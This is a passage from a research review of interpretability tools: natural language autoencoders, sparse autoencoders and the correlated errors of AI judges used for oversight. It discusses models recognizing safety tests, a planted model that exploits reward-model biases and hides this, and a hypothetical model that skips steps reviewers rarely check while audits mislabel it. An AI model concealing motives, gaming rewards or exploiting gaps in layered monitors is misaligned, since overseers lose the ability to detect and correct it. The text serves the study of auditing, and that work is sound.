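NLAs replace the scorer with a reconstructor, which has to rebuild the target's activation from the description. Descriptions can still contain false claims, even though these might seem likely to produce a bad copy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check claims from the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 against the text, and found that the NLA often gets details wrong and is more reliable about themes. In one case, Opus 4.6 was reading a couplet about a hungry rabbit, and a description mentioned an earlier line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", that didn't exist.

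Reinforcement learning improved reconstruction, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that one might expect more training to reduce this rate, since true claims help reconstruction more than false ones on average. That advantage may be too small to have much effect, or false claims may carry useful information in a misleading form. A description that names the wrong Korean king still indicates that the text is about Korean history.

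Reading for themes, as these researchers recommend, reduces the damage from invented details. It does little against an imported category, because a word like "deception" is itself a theme. The checks also covered only claims about the text. They could not test claims that the model was planning, hiding or suspecting something, which are the claims an auditor most wants to rely on.

### Identifying an activation and describing it

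Training never requires the reconstructor to choose between two descriptions of the same activation. Denamganaï argues that we should therefore expect descriptions to become good for identifying an activation, but not for telling a true account of it from a false one.

The test of a published Qwen NLA fits this argument. The reconstructor always favored the verbalizer's own description over descriptions of other activations, but it favored that description over rival descriptions containing one false claim only 60% of the time (95% interval: 47% to 73%).

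One rival description of a conversation about trademark compliance differed from the original only in saying "copyright" instead of "trademark". When the reconstructor had to pick the right activation out of 40, it succeeded 94.9% of the time with the rivals and 95.0% with the originals. The rebuilt activation was already about 22 degrees away from the real one. A rival with one false claim increased that angle by 0.06 degrees on average, while a light rewording that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees.

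The 60% may understate how well the reconstructor distinguishes true claims from false ones, because Denamganaï had to assume that the original descriptions were true. NLAs make many false claims, so some comparisons were probably between two false claims. If only a third of the claims were true before they were altered, and the reconstructor chose at random between two false ones, then 60% overall would mean about 80% on the comparisons that included a true claim. But the angles suggest that even a reliable preference for truth would be very small, so it would have little effect on reinforcement learning.

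*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026), another audit of a Qwen NLA, supports the same conclusion. Dingeto changed specific claims in the NLA's descriptions one at a time and measured the effect on reconstruction. Only about 2% of 1,517 claims made a noticeable difference. The true figure is probably higher, because the method also missed most cases in a control where the activation was known to contain the topic. Paraphrasing the descriptions had little effect on reconstruction, but masking their content words made it much worse, so reconstruction seems to depend more on the gist of a description than on any particular fact.

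In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld give a more general argument. They imagine a description in which an activation responds to apologetic words such as "sorry" because the model has decided to break bad news gently. The reference to apologetic words identifies the activation, while the reference to a decision is a claim about what the activation does. If the first part is enough to rebuild the activation, someone could delete the claim about the decision without lowering the score, or replace it with the false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. The replacement would change the score only to the extent that its wording changed the rebuilt activation, regardless of whether the claim was true.

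This shows that a high score doesn't establish what an activation does, though the score could still be related to the truth about it. If the target's activations reflect what it is about to do, a true account of this might usually produce a closer reconstruction than a false one. Researchers would have to test that on claims about the model's processing, because the deletion experiments and Denamganaï's rivals both used claims about the text.

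Šekrst and Geld apply the argument to evidence that models sometimes recognize a safety test without mentioning it. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer and declined. Its written reasoning didn't suggest that the situation was a test, but according to an NLA description, the situation felt "like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not observe what the model believed, so they checked whether the frequency of such descriptions changed as expected under different conditions. They compared tests with real use, rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, and steered the model's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested. The frequency changed as expected in all three cases.

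According to Šekrst and Geld, these results show that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but not whether that state is a belief about being tested. A state that responds to artificial prompts or an exam format could produce the same changes. The steering result is some evidence against the exam-format explanation, because the researchers derived the direction from a prompt that told the model it was being tested. But that direction could also represent only the topic of testing. The NLA measure flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, and in both the user and the model were discussing how to design evaluations.

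"The model believes it is being tested" may therefore be a category imported from how people describe someone reacting to an exam. Researchers could check this by keeping the exam format and adding convincing evidence that a real student is asking for help. The descriptions should then mention a test less often if the model has a belief about being tested, and about as often as before if it responds only to the format.

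### Rewarding true claims

The most direct repair is to reward a verbalizer for being right. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B in the usual way for 500 steps and then added a judge for 50 more. The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, saw the text and four possible continuations, and gave each description a score s from 1 to 9 for accuracy. The verbalizer's reward became

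reward = reconstruction reward + β(s − 5)/4

with β set so that the judge accounted for about half of the variation in reward. Checkable claims became substantially more accurate.

When the researchers used a judge throughout training, the verbalizer learned to avoid errors by being vague. One text announced an event at which a university's Korean program would recognize its students. An ordinary NLA invented details about Berkeley and Loyola, while the one trained with the judge produced "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation". Using the judge only in a short final phase mostly avoided this problem.

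This repair removes noise, such as invented names and quotations, and could remove a category that plainly doesn't fit the text, but it is unlikely to remove a plausible one. The judge fails the independence condition because it is closely related to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which supplied the verbalizer's vocabulary by writing the summaries it first trained on. If both call every misleading invoice "fraud", the judge will accept the word. Under the judge's instructions, claims it can't check, including those about the model's inner state, also "earn nothing and cost nothing", so a false account of a motive loses no reward.

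The repair had one measurable drawback. Researchers sometimes test a verbalizer by adding to the target's activations a concept that doesn't appear in the text. After training with the judge, the verbalizer reported such concepts less often. A likely reason is that it had learned to stick to what the text supports. A verbalizer like that would be less useful to an auditor who wants to know what a model thinks but doesn't say.

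Another option is to train NLAs on the comparisons they do badly. Denamganaï proposes adding a loss term that rewards the reconstructor and verbalizer for ranking a true account above close rivals. In principle, this could correct an imported category if the right category is among the rivals and someone knows it is right. Anyone can read the conversation to decide between "trademark" and "copyright", but nobody has an answer to train on for "hiding the mismatch" and "correcting the tool".

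### Making the target easier to read

Dingeto proposes changing the target model but not the verbalizer, partly because of experiments with short artificial stories and marketplace scenes whose content the researcher knew exactly. In all five runs with ordinary NLA training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, as if "cat" always meant a dog.

A second reconstructor that had never seen the verbalizer's descriptions exposed the codes. Changing a word that carried a code affected the first reconstructor 53% to 89% of the time, but the second only 8% to 23% of the time. True words mattered to both. An independent reconstructor could therefore catch an imported category if the word is badly wrong in ordinary English. It would be much less likely to catch "fraud" in place of "deception", because a reader would expect a similar activation from either word. Denamganaï found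 little sign of private codes in the published Qwen NLA, where rewording by an outside model did almost no harm, so the codes may be more common in simple artificial settings.

In Dingeto's method, researchers first choose some content that they want to be able to check. While the target learns to predict text, simple linear classifiers try to read this content from its activations, and the target also learns to make them succeed:

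total loss = prediction loss + w × classifier loss

where w sets how much the second part counts. Afterwards, researchers train new probes and use them to check what a verbalizer claims.

This worked well with 64 chosen words and Pythia-160M as the target, and it barely worsened the model's predictions. Given a true and a false claim that a word had appeared, a new probe ranked the true one higher 96% of the time, compared with 82% for a model without the extra training. The verbalizer was right about the words it named 44% of the time, up from 6%. Dingeto also simulated an attacker who swapped true words in a description for false ones while keeping the reconstruction score as high as possible. The probe still ranked true claims above the false ones 95% of the time, while the probe for the ordinary model fell to chance.

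But on words that nobody had chosen in advance, the probe for the specially trained model did no better than the ordinary one. The method also shows only what an activation stores, and changing the stored content hardly affected the model's behavior.

Both limits matter for imported categories. Suppose that developers choose "deception" and train the target model until a probe can detect it. The label would fit, but perhaps only because training had put the developers' category into the model. The model's behavior might depend on some other category, which the probe would not reveal. The method reliably catches false statements about content that people have already defined, but it can't test whether they defined the right content.

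### Testing what the description predicts

Causal tests have the best chance of exposing an imported category, because the target's behavior doesn't depend on anyone's vocabulary. Šekrst and Geld describe an example from earlier work by Anthropic. When Claude Haiku 3.5 is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it answers "Austin", and a feature labeled "Texas" is active while it does so. If that label is right, replacing the feature with one for California should change the answer to "Sacramento", and it did. A label such as "large southern city" would also fit the feature's activity on Dallas, Houston and El Paso, but it would give no reason to expect "Sacramento" after the replacement.

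NLAs allow a similar test using words. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". The NLA's description at the end of that line suggested the model was planning to end the next line with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. When they used the edit to steer the model, it ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

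The experiment is weaker evidence for the description than it first appears, because adding a direction for "mouse" might make a model write about mice even if it had no plan. The test with rewards for odd and even numbers avoids this weakness, since the edit only changed "reward" to "penalty" and didn't specify a number. Šekrst and Geld point out that even there, the edit might have worked like an extra instruction in the prompt. In that case, the result would show that the activation influences the choice, but not that it is a belief about rewards.

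They suggest using such edits as a routine check. Researchers would change the part of a description that says what the activation does. If the rebuilt activation stays the same, the score gives no support to that part, and they should mark it as unverified. If the rebuilt activation changes, they can add the difference to the target's activation and see whether the model behaves as the description predicts. To detect an imported category, they would also have to test the description against a rival in a case where the two predict different behavior.

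One of Bazzani and Mossing's evaluations is a suitable case because the model's own behavior determines which of two explanations for a mistake is right. Qwen3-8B was given 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked, which it sometimes chose. The researchers then removed the mark from the last question. If Qwen now answered correctly, the mark had misled it. If it gave the same wrong answer, it probably couldn't have answered correctly anyway. A judge had to decide from the NLA description which of the two had happened.

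Performance on this task improved for the first 100 training steps and then plateaued, although reconstruction kept improving. The researchers tried changing the method, but none of the changes helped much. They suggest that a single activation may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. If so, no verbalizer could report it, and auditors would have to run the experiment each time.

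Causal tests can also reveal a contrast that nobody thought of. If researchers turned up the invented German feature while a model was writing an English recipe, the recipe would probably switch to German, and they would see that "contract law" was wrong even if they had never thought to test the label on German recipes. Turning up a feature labeled "deception" could make a model write stories about swindlers or lie to its user, and these results would point to different features. Someone still has to recognize the difference in the output, and a scorer that only checks whether the text relates to deception would count both as successes.

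## Is there one right set of categories inside a model?

The German example stipulated the correct label for its feature, but nobody can do that for GPT-2's feature 5231. GPT-2 may not sort text into any single set of categories. If it doesn't, an explainer that writes "deception" where another would write "fraud" hasn't necessarily made a mistake, because an imported category is an error only if the target model has categories of its own that the label gets wrong.

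### One explanation, or one for each scale

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a well-trained network contains a single underlying explanation of its own behavior, which they call the ur-explanation. It consists of the computations the network performs on its learned representations.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the no-miracles argument twice to conclude that the ur-explanation is well defined and unique. First, they infer from networks' success on new cases that there is something to find. Then they suppose that a researcher's explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and that interventions confirm what those activations represent. This success would also be a miracle if the explanation were far from the ur-explanation, so it is probably close.

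The argument supports existence much better than uniqueness. Two different explanations could each predict the activations at every layer, and both would then pass the second step. Uniqueness is trivial for a complete record of the arithmetic that the network performs on an input. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves say that such a record is usually a poor explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. A useful explanation has to group some things and leave others out, and there may be several good ways to do that.

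The saying that a network can be interpreted only at a given scale of precision suggests that there is more than one right set of categories. *Dmitry's Koan* (Vaintrob, 2025) explains the saying with two extremes. At one extreme, most of a large Llama model's improvement in prediction over random weights can be accounted for by counts of which words tend to follow the previous two or three, but nobody would say that these counts explain Llama. At the other, an explanation would have to cover every accidental detail that training produced.

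A natural stopping point between these extremes is hard to find. If fans have posted a quotation from an obscure novel a few dozen times, it may appear in both the training text and the test text. A part of the network that recites the quotation would then improve predictions even on new documents, but most explanations should still leave that part out. Vaintrob suggests making the model worse in some general way, for example by adding noise to its weights, and checking which findings survive. In a reply to readers, Vaintrob compares this to heating hydrogen gas until the molecules break up and only atoms remain.

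A feature inside a model can be described accurately at more than one level of detail, but some descriptions are wrong at every level. "Deception" could be a fair coarse label for a feature that responds only to deception about money. It would be wrong, even as a coarse label, for a feature that responds mainly to honest disputes over invoices.

### The same data, different features

If a network had one set of features and SAEs reliably found it, two SAEs trained on the same activations would agree. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with Pythia-160M. Their SAEs read the same text in the same order and differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. An algorithm paired each feature in one SAE with a partner in the other, and they compared the paired directions by cosine similarity:

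cos(d, d′) = (d · d′) / (‖d‖ ‖d′‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if the similarity was at least 0.7 for both the weights that detect the feature and the weights that rebuild the activation from it.

Only 42% of about 32,000 features were shared. For a larger SAE with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one SAE appeared in none of the others.

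Some of these unshared features had labels that scored well. One label, "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", had a detection score of 0.865. The feature's nearest partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 and a label about small groups of characters inside longer words. A catalog can therefore contain an accurate label for a feature that would not have appeared with another seed.

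Agreement rose with longer training and fell as SAEs grew. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) retrained a very small SAE, with only 15 features, five times, and 93% of the features matched between runs. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the SAE's training objective, which has many solutions that no small adjustment can improve. This property of the objective would hold even if the network had exactly one set of features.

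In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 to study the features that don't reappear from one run to the next. On average, a feature from one run reappeared in about 75% of the others, but most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. Removing a set of stable features harmed reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Machine-written labels for unstable features also tended to be about spelling and punctuation, and 39% of them contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable features.

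Individual unstable features rarely came back, but together they occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. Different sets of features can describe the same region, just as a map's axes can run north and east or northeast and northwest, and either pair can locate every point. When Gerasimov and colleagues put known features into a region of this kind in artificial data, SAEs recovered the region but not the individual features. At least part of the difference between seeds is therefore in how the SAEs divide up a region that they all find.

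Feature 5231 is active on about four tokens in a thousand, which is close to the average for stable features in this study and more than twice the average for unstable ones. This is only weak evidence that the feature is stable, because it comes from a different layer and SAE than the features in the study. Retraining its SAE with new seeds would show whether the feature is stable.

### Features that split and combine

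Changing the number of features raises a harder problem, because SAEs of different sizes can produce different sets of features without any set being wrong. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs find a unique, complete list of features that can't be divided further.

To test for completeness, they added single features from an SAE with 1,536 features to one with 768, both trained on GPT-2. Some additions improved the copy of the activation, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. For example, the larger SAE had a feature for "make sure" with no counterpart in the smaller one. Other additions made the copy worse because the smaller SAE already represented the same information, which was then counted twice.

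Larger SAEs also combine features. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colors and three shapes. An SAE with six features can have one for each color and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two. An SAE with nine features can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Training rewards having few active features, so it favors the nine combinations even if the network represents color and shape separately.

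Leask and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2. They trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a first one that had 49,152 features. The second SAE broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts with labels such as scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. Overall, the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the first SAE's directions. Still, when given only the labels of a feature's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. GPT-4o mini had also written the labels, so some of this success may come from its own associations with Einstein.

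"Fraud" could be a combination of this kind. On a forged invoice, a small SAE might activate one feature for deception and another for money, while a larger SAE might activate a single feature for fraud. Two explainers could then label the two SAEs' features differently and both be right. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether any network has indivisible units, and they advise researchers to choose the SAE size that suits their task.

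### Good scores from nearly random features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations generated from 3,200 known features, so there was a right answer to find. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were active much more often than others. Each of the four SAE designs had room for exactly 3,200 features and explained about 71% of the variance. But three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mostly the ones that were active most often, and the fourth recovered 43%. Recovering features from real networks may be even harder, because real features, unlike these, are unlikely to occur independently.

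The artificial data in this experiment was built with one right set of features, and SAEs missed most of them while reconstructing the activations fairly well. This weakens any argument that a model has no categories because SAEs fail.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and restricted what some of them could learn. In the mildest restriction, each feature's direction had to stay within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of its random starting point. These SAEs did almost as well as ordinary ones:

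| Measure | Restricted | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of predictions from labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding a concept with one feature | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

In the causal editing test, researchers transfer some feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". If the edit works, the model writes that Paris is in Japan but still writes that people in Paris speak French. The restricted SAEs did as well on this test as ordinary ones, so even success in a causal test doesn't show that an SAE has found the features a model uses. A procedure had learned which features to transfer, and with tens of thousands available, some combination may work whatever the individual features represent.

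"Nearly random" slightly overstates how little these SAEs learned. A similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, so one that starts perpendicular to a useful direction can reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. That is a lot of learning, though too little for Paulo and Belrose to count the two as the same feature. When Korznikov and colleagues allowed no turning, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the causal score to about 0.6. They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs.

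### What different networks share

Researchers can also look for common structure without any SAE, by measuring whether separate networks treat the same inputs as similar. The Platonic representation hypothesis rests largely on measurements of this kind. In one common test, researchers take a set of captioned pictures. For each one, they find the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then count how many items are on both lists. If the models have nothing in common, the expected overlap for k neighbors among n items is

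k / (n − 1)

or 1% for ten neighbors among 1,001 items.

Other measures compare the whole pattern of similarities. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that these scores can rise with model size even when the models share nothing. The score expected by chance grows with the number of entries in an activation. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, which gives deeper models more chances to score high by luck. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304.

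Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the data so that pictures no longer went with their captions, repeating the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers, and counting only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. The apparent convergence on the global measures largely disappeared. The networks still matched on which items were neighbors, but not on how far away those neighbors were. The researchers proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge only on which things are near each other.

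That correction may have removed too much. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the global trend can vanish because of how the method corrects for choosing the best layers, so global convergence is still an open question. They also point out that the Platonic hypothesis claims the strongest kind of agreement, while its evidence is neighbor overlap, one of the weaker kinds. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", which seems fair for neighborhoods but too strong for global convergence.

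When two networks place the same items near each other, that puts some limits on how those items can be labeled. If both networks put a forged invoice near other forged invoices, and a child's lie near other children's lies, then a label that groups forged invoices with recipes is probably wrong for both. But the networks could match in these respects and still differ in whether a single category covers both forged invoices and children's lies.

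### Reading Qwen's features through Gemma

A small 2026 experiment tested more directly whether one model's features make sense in another. It used the verbalizers of two published NLAs, one trained for Qwen2.5-7B and the other for Gemma 3 27B. The experimenter ran 1,000 Wikipedia sentences through both models and fitted a linear map to predict Gemma's activations from Qwen's. On held-out sentences, the predicted and real activations had a cosine similarity of 0.868.

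The map then carried the directions of 45 Qwen features, on topics such as war, music and cooking, into Gemma's activation space. Gemma's verbalizer described the mapped directions, although it had never been trained on Qwen's activations. Each description was more similar, on average, to the Qwen verbalizer's description of the same feature than to its descriptions of the other 44. The average difference was 0.16 on a scale of text similarity, and 0.21 after the experimenter mixed in some of Gemma's average activation to make the input look more normal.

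The map was fitted to ordinary sentences, yet it carried the topics of the 45 features across, which is evidence that the two models arrange topics in related ways. Success would have meant little if the map had been fitted to the features themselves, because a linear map can send 45 directions almost anywhere. How much the models share is less clear, because topics as different as war and cooking are easy to tell apart. Gemma's verbalizer described one Qwen feature, which Neuronpedia labels "food and recipes", as being about preparing mushrooms. An error of that size could turn "deception" into "fraud". The verbalizers are also less independent than the models, because both NLAs started from summaries written by Claude, so some of the similarity in wording could come from Claude. A stricter test would check whether Gemma's verbalizer distinguishes closely related features.

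### The tool or the model

| Result | What it shows about the tool | What it shows about the model |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features change with the seed | Training can end in many different solutions | Nothing by itself |
| Unstable features fill the same region | SAEs choose different axes | The region is really there |
| Features combine in larger SAEs | The preference for few active features affects the categories | Several levels of detail fit its activations |
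| SAEs miss known features in artificial data | A good copy doesn't guarantee the right features | Nothing, since the data came from no model |
| Restricted SAEs score well | The scores can't certify individual features | Very little |
| Networks agree about neighbors | No SAE is involved | It shares some similarities with other models |
| Gemma's verbalizer describes Qwen's features | A verbalizer can work beyond its own model | Broad topics carry over, fine distinctions may not |

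The evidence fits better with models having a definite structure that people can divide up in more than one way than with models having no structure. The results against a single set of features don't show that structure is absent. If it were, the region filled by unstable features should change from run to run, and neighbors should match across networks no more often than chance predicts.

### Several true descriptions and some false ones

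Two descriptions of a network could use different categories and both be right, just as a village can be described as three miles east and four miles north of a station, or as five miles away in a direction 37 degrees east of north. "Ten miles south" would be wrong whatever axes were used. One description of a network might use "deception" and "money" where another uses "fraud", "other lies" and "honest business". Both could correctly predict the network's activations on a forged invoice, a child's lie and a genuine receipt. A description that grouped the receipt with the forged invoice and left out the lie would fail.

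Sometimes the available text isn't enough to decide between the options. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably tell them apart without further assumptions. If every lie in a collection of text were about money, and every passage about money contained a lie, nothing in the text would lead an SAE to separate lying from money. As with the German recipes, new text would help, here lies about other things and honest passages about money.

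Causal tests also narrow the choice. If a network uses one component for all deception, disabling it should affect how the network handles both the invoice and the child's lie. If the network has a separate component for fraud, disabling that component should not affect how it handles the child's lie. Researchers can run this test even when both descriptions fit the recorded activity equally well.

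Even so, several descriptions may pass. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) took fixed behaviors of neural networks and searched for every explanation that met the field's usual standards. More than one part of a network could reproduce a behavior, one part could have several interpretations, and several different algorithms could match the network's internal states under causal tests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation to match the activations at every layer, which is stricter than requiring it to match a single behavior. It is also stricter to require that an explanation predict the effects of interventions that weren't used to find it. These requirements should eliminate many candidates, but nobody has shown that they always leave exactly one.

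An auditor doesn't need there to be one right set of categories. "Deception" and "fraud" lead to different predictions about a child who denies eating a cake, and the target model's response to that passage doesn't depend on which word the explainer prefers. If the two words led to the same predictions about every passage and every intervention, choosing between them would be a matter of convenience, and neither could be an imported category in any harmful sense.

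## What shared categories mean for AI oversight of AI

The difference between "deception" and "fraud" matters most when a model does something harmful that neither word covers. Suppose a model that works on long tasks learns to skip the steps its reviewers rarely check, without lying or taking anyone's money. An explainer with no category for this might label the responsible feature "concise summaries". A scorer then finds that the label predicts the feature's activity fairly well, because skipping steps makes reports shorter. Another model grades the audit report and does not flag the label as a problem. Finally, a person reads the positive-sounding description that the model "adapts its level of detail to the reader".

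The hazard goes unnoticed only if the interpreter, the scorer, the grading model and the person all fail. If A, B, C and D stand for these failures in order, the probability is

P(unnoticed) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A, B) × P(D | A, B, C)

where the bar means "given that". Four stages make a strong defense if each has a good chance of catching what the earlier ones missed. But if they all sort things in the same way, the first failure makes the others much more likely.

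There seems to be no published case of a real hazard that got through all four stages. Such a case would be hard to document, because the only trace would be a reassuring report. So each link has to be judged separately, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### How strong each link is

Artificial tests support the first link fairly well. In PersonaQA, for example, a verbalizer gave stereotypical answers instead of the facts the target had learned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the further possibility that a target encodes some information in a form it can't put into words. A model with a hidden trigger for bad behavior might be unable to name the trigger even if other methods can detect it. They haven't found this to be a barrier in their audits so far, but an audit that relied on descriptions would be unlikely to reveal it. Nobody knows how many real hazards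 involve information like this.

The evidence is strongest for the scorer. An NLA's reconstructor scored the original description above one with a single false claim only 60% of the time, and labels with high scores have often turned out to be wrong. For the grading model, there is plenty of evidence that models share mistakes, but it comes from other tasks.

The human link has the least evidence. One researcher, who had read the explainers' shared phrases first, initially rejected a label but later accepted it. In another study, an explainer's note misled one participant. Each is a single case, so a better test would be to give people well-written audit reports, some of them wrong, and count how many of the wrong ones they accept.

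Automation may also remove a useful warning sign. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the writing in NLA descriptions got steadily worse during training, so anyone who reads the descriptions directly can see that they are rough. Someone who saw only the agent's report from the automated audit would see the claims but not the garbled writing.

### When one checker is wrong

Suppose two models check the same findings, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. For two checkers with error rate p whose errors have a correlation of ρ, the general formula is

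P(both wrong) = p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

With ρ = 0.6, this gives 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.136, or 13.6%. The second checker catches only 32% of the first one's errors, whereas an independent checker would catch 80%.

A correlation of 0.6 between judges' errors is realistic for today's leading models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses, and compared the choices with trusted answers. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.56 on one set of pairs and 0.60 on another set about safety. On the first set, each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The 0.56 estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.68, because the 400 pairs contain only about 30 errors per judge.

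Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. On the first set, leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and small open models was only 0.07.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. On a leaderboard with 71 models and four options per question, they did so 60% of the time, against one third by chance. On another with 349 models and usually ten options, the rate was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same developer agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong,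 although no public record connects the two models. An auditor therefore can't assume that two models are independent just because they have different names.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracy would show. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in the more capable groups made more similar mistakes. Models acting as judges also favored models similar to themselves. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was 10 percentage points more accurate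 on a multiple-choice version of the questions. The bias remained when Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. They don't claim to have shown that similarity causes the bias, because nobody has a good way to make a model less similar to others without also making it worse.

Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers and found an average error correlation of 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

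9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time.

The models in this study judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the right answer was the majority view of 100 people. Of the confusions in which every model was wrong, 51% involved wrongly choosing "contradiction", although only 16.5% of the items were contradictions. The models apparently applied "contradiction" more broadly than people do. This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing a shared category, since the models had all the information they needed and still sorted the sentences differently from people. The human annotators' errors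 also overlapped, but less than the models' errors did.

A majority vote can discard the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of fifteen models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. An auditor should therefore investigate a lone dissenting answer before rejecting it.

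None of these studies tested feature labels or descriptions of activations. Errors might overlap less in free text, which offers many more ways to be wrong than a multiple-choice question. Or they might overlap more, because the interpreter and the grader often work from the same misleading snippets. The grader will therefore probably repeat some of the interpreter's mistakes, but nobody has measured how many.

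### A planted motive

The audit of a Claude Haiku 3.5 model with a hidden motive gives some grounds for optimism about the first link. Researchers first trained this target on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, the models that score answers during training. These biases included favoring chocolate in recipes and penalizing advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the target to act on 47 of the biases and conceal this. An auditing agent won if it discovered that the target knew its odd behaviors exploited known errors in reward models.

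In a typical successful run, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe and ran the NLA over the answer. Some descriptions attributed the chocolate to "known reward model biases". The NLA's training text contained none of the invented documents, and these agents could not search the target's training data. SAEs trained on the same kind of general text had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the common cause.

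The verbalizer had an advantage, however, because it began as a copy of a target that had already learned from those documents, so it had both the idea and the English phrase for it. The result also depended on the layer. The researchers chose one just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the network named individual biases but never mentioned reward models. An auditor without the earlier work could easily have chosen the wrong layer and missed the cause.

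The auditing agent's own expectations also hindered its search. Agents did better with only the data from the first stage of training than with the data from all stages. Agents with all the data searched mainly in the later stages, apparently because they expected misalignment to originate there. The invented documents were in the earlier data, and agents given only that data often found them almost immediately by searching for "reward model". Like the astronomers who had only stars and comets in mind, the agents with all the data missed available evidence because of what they expected.

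Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also corrected their grading rubric. They judged that an earlier version gave too little credit to reports that relied on the model's internals, so they added a clause to credit such evidence. The change was reasonable, but they needed to know the right answer to see that the old rubric was rejecting good reports. In a real audit, nobody would have that answer, so a rubric could lead auditors to reject a correct finding for the same reason without noticing.

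The audit shows that an NLA can bring up a category the auditor didn't ask about, but not that it can bring up one nobody had chosen in advance. The researchers had invented the motive, described it in English and trained the target on the description. Anthropic calls the exercise a toy model of misalignment. A harder version would reward a model for behaviors with a common cause that no document describes. Agents would then have to explain the cause in their own words, and researchers could check the explanation by using it to predict new behaviors.

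### Signs that a model recognizes a test

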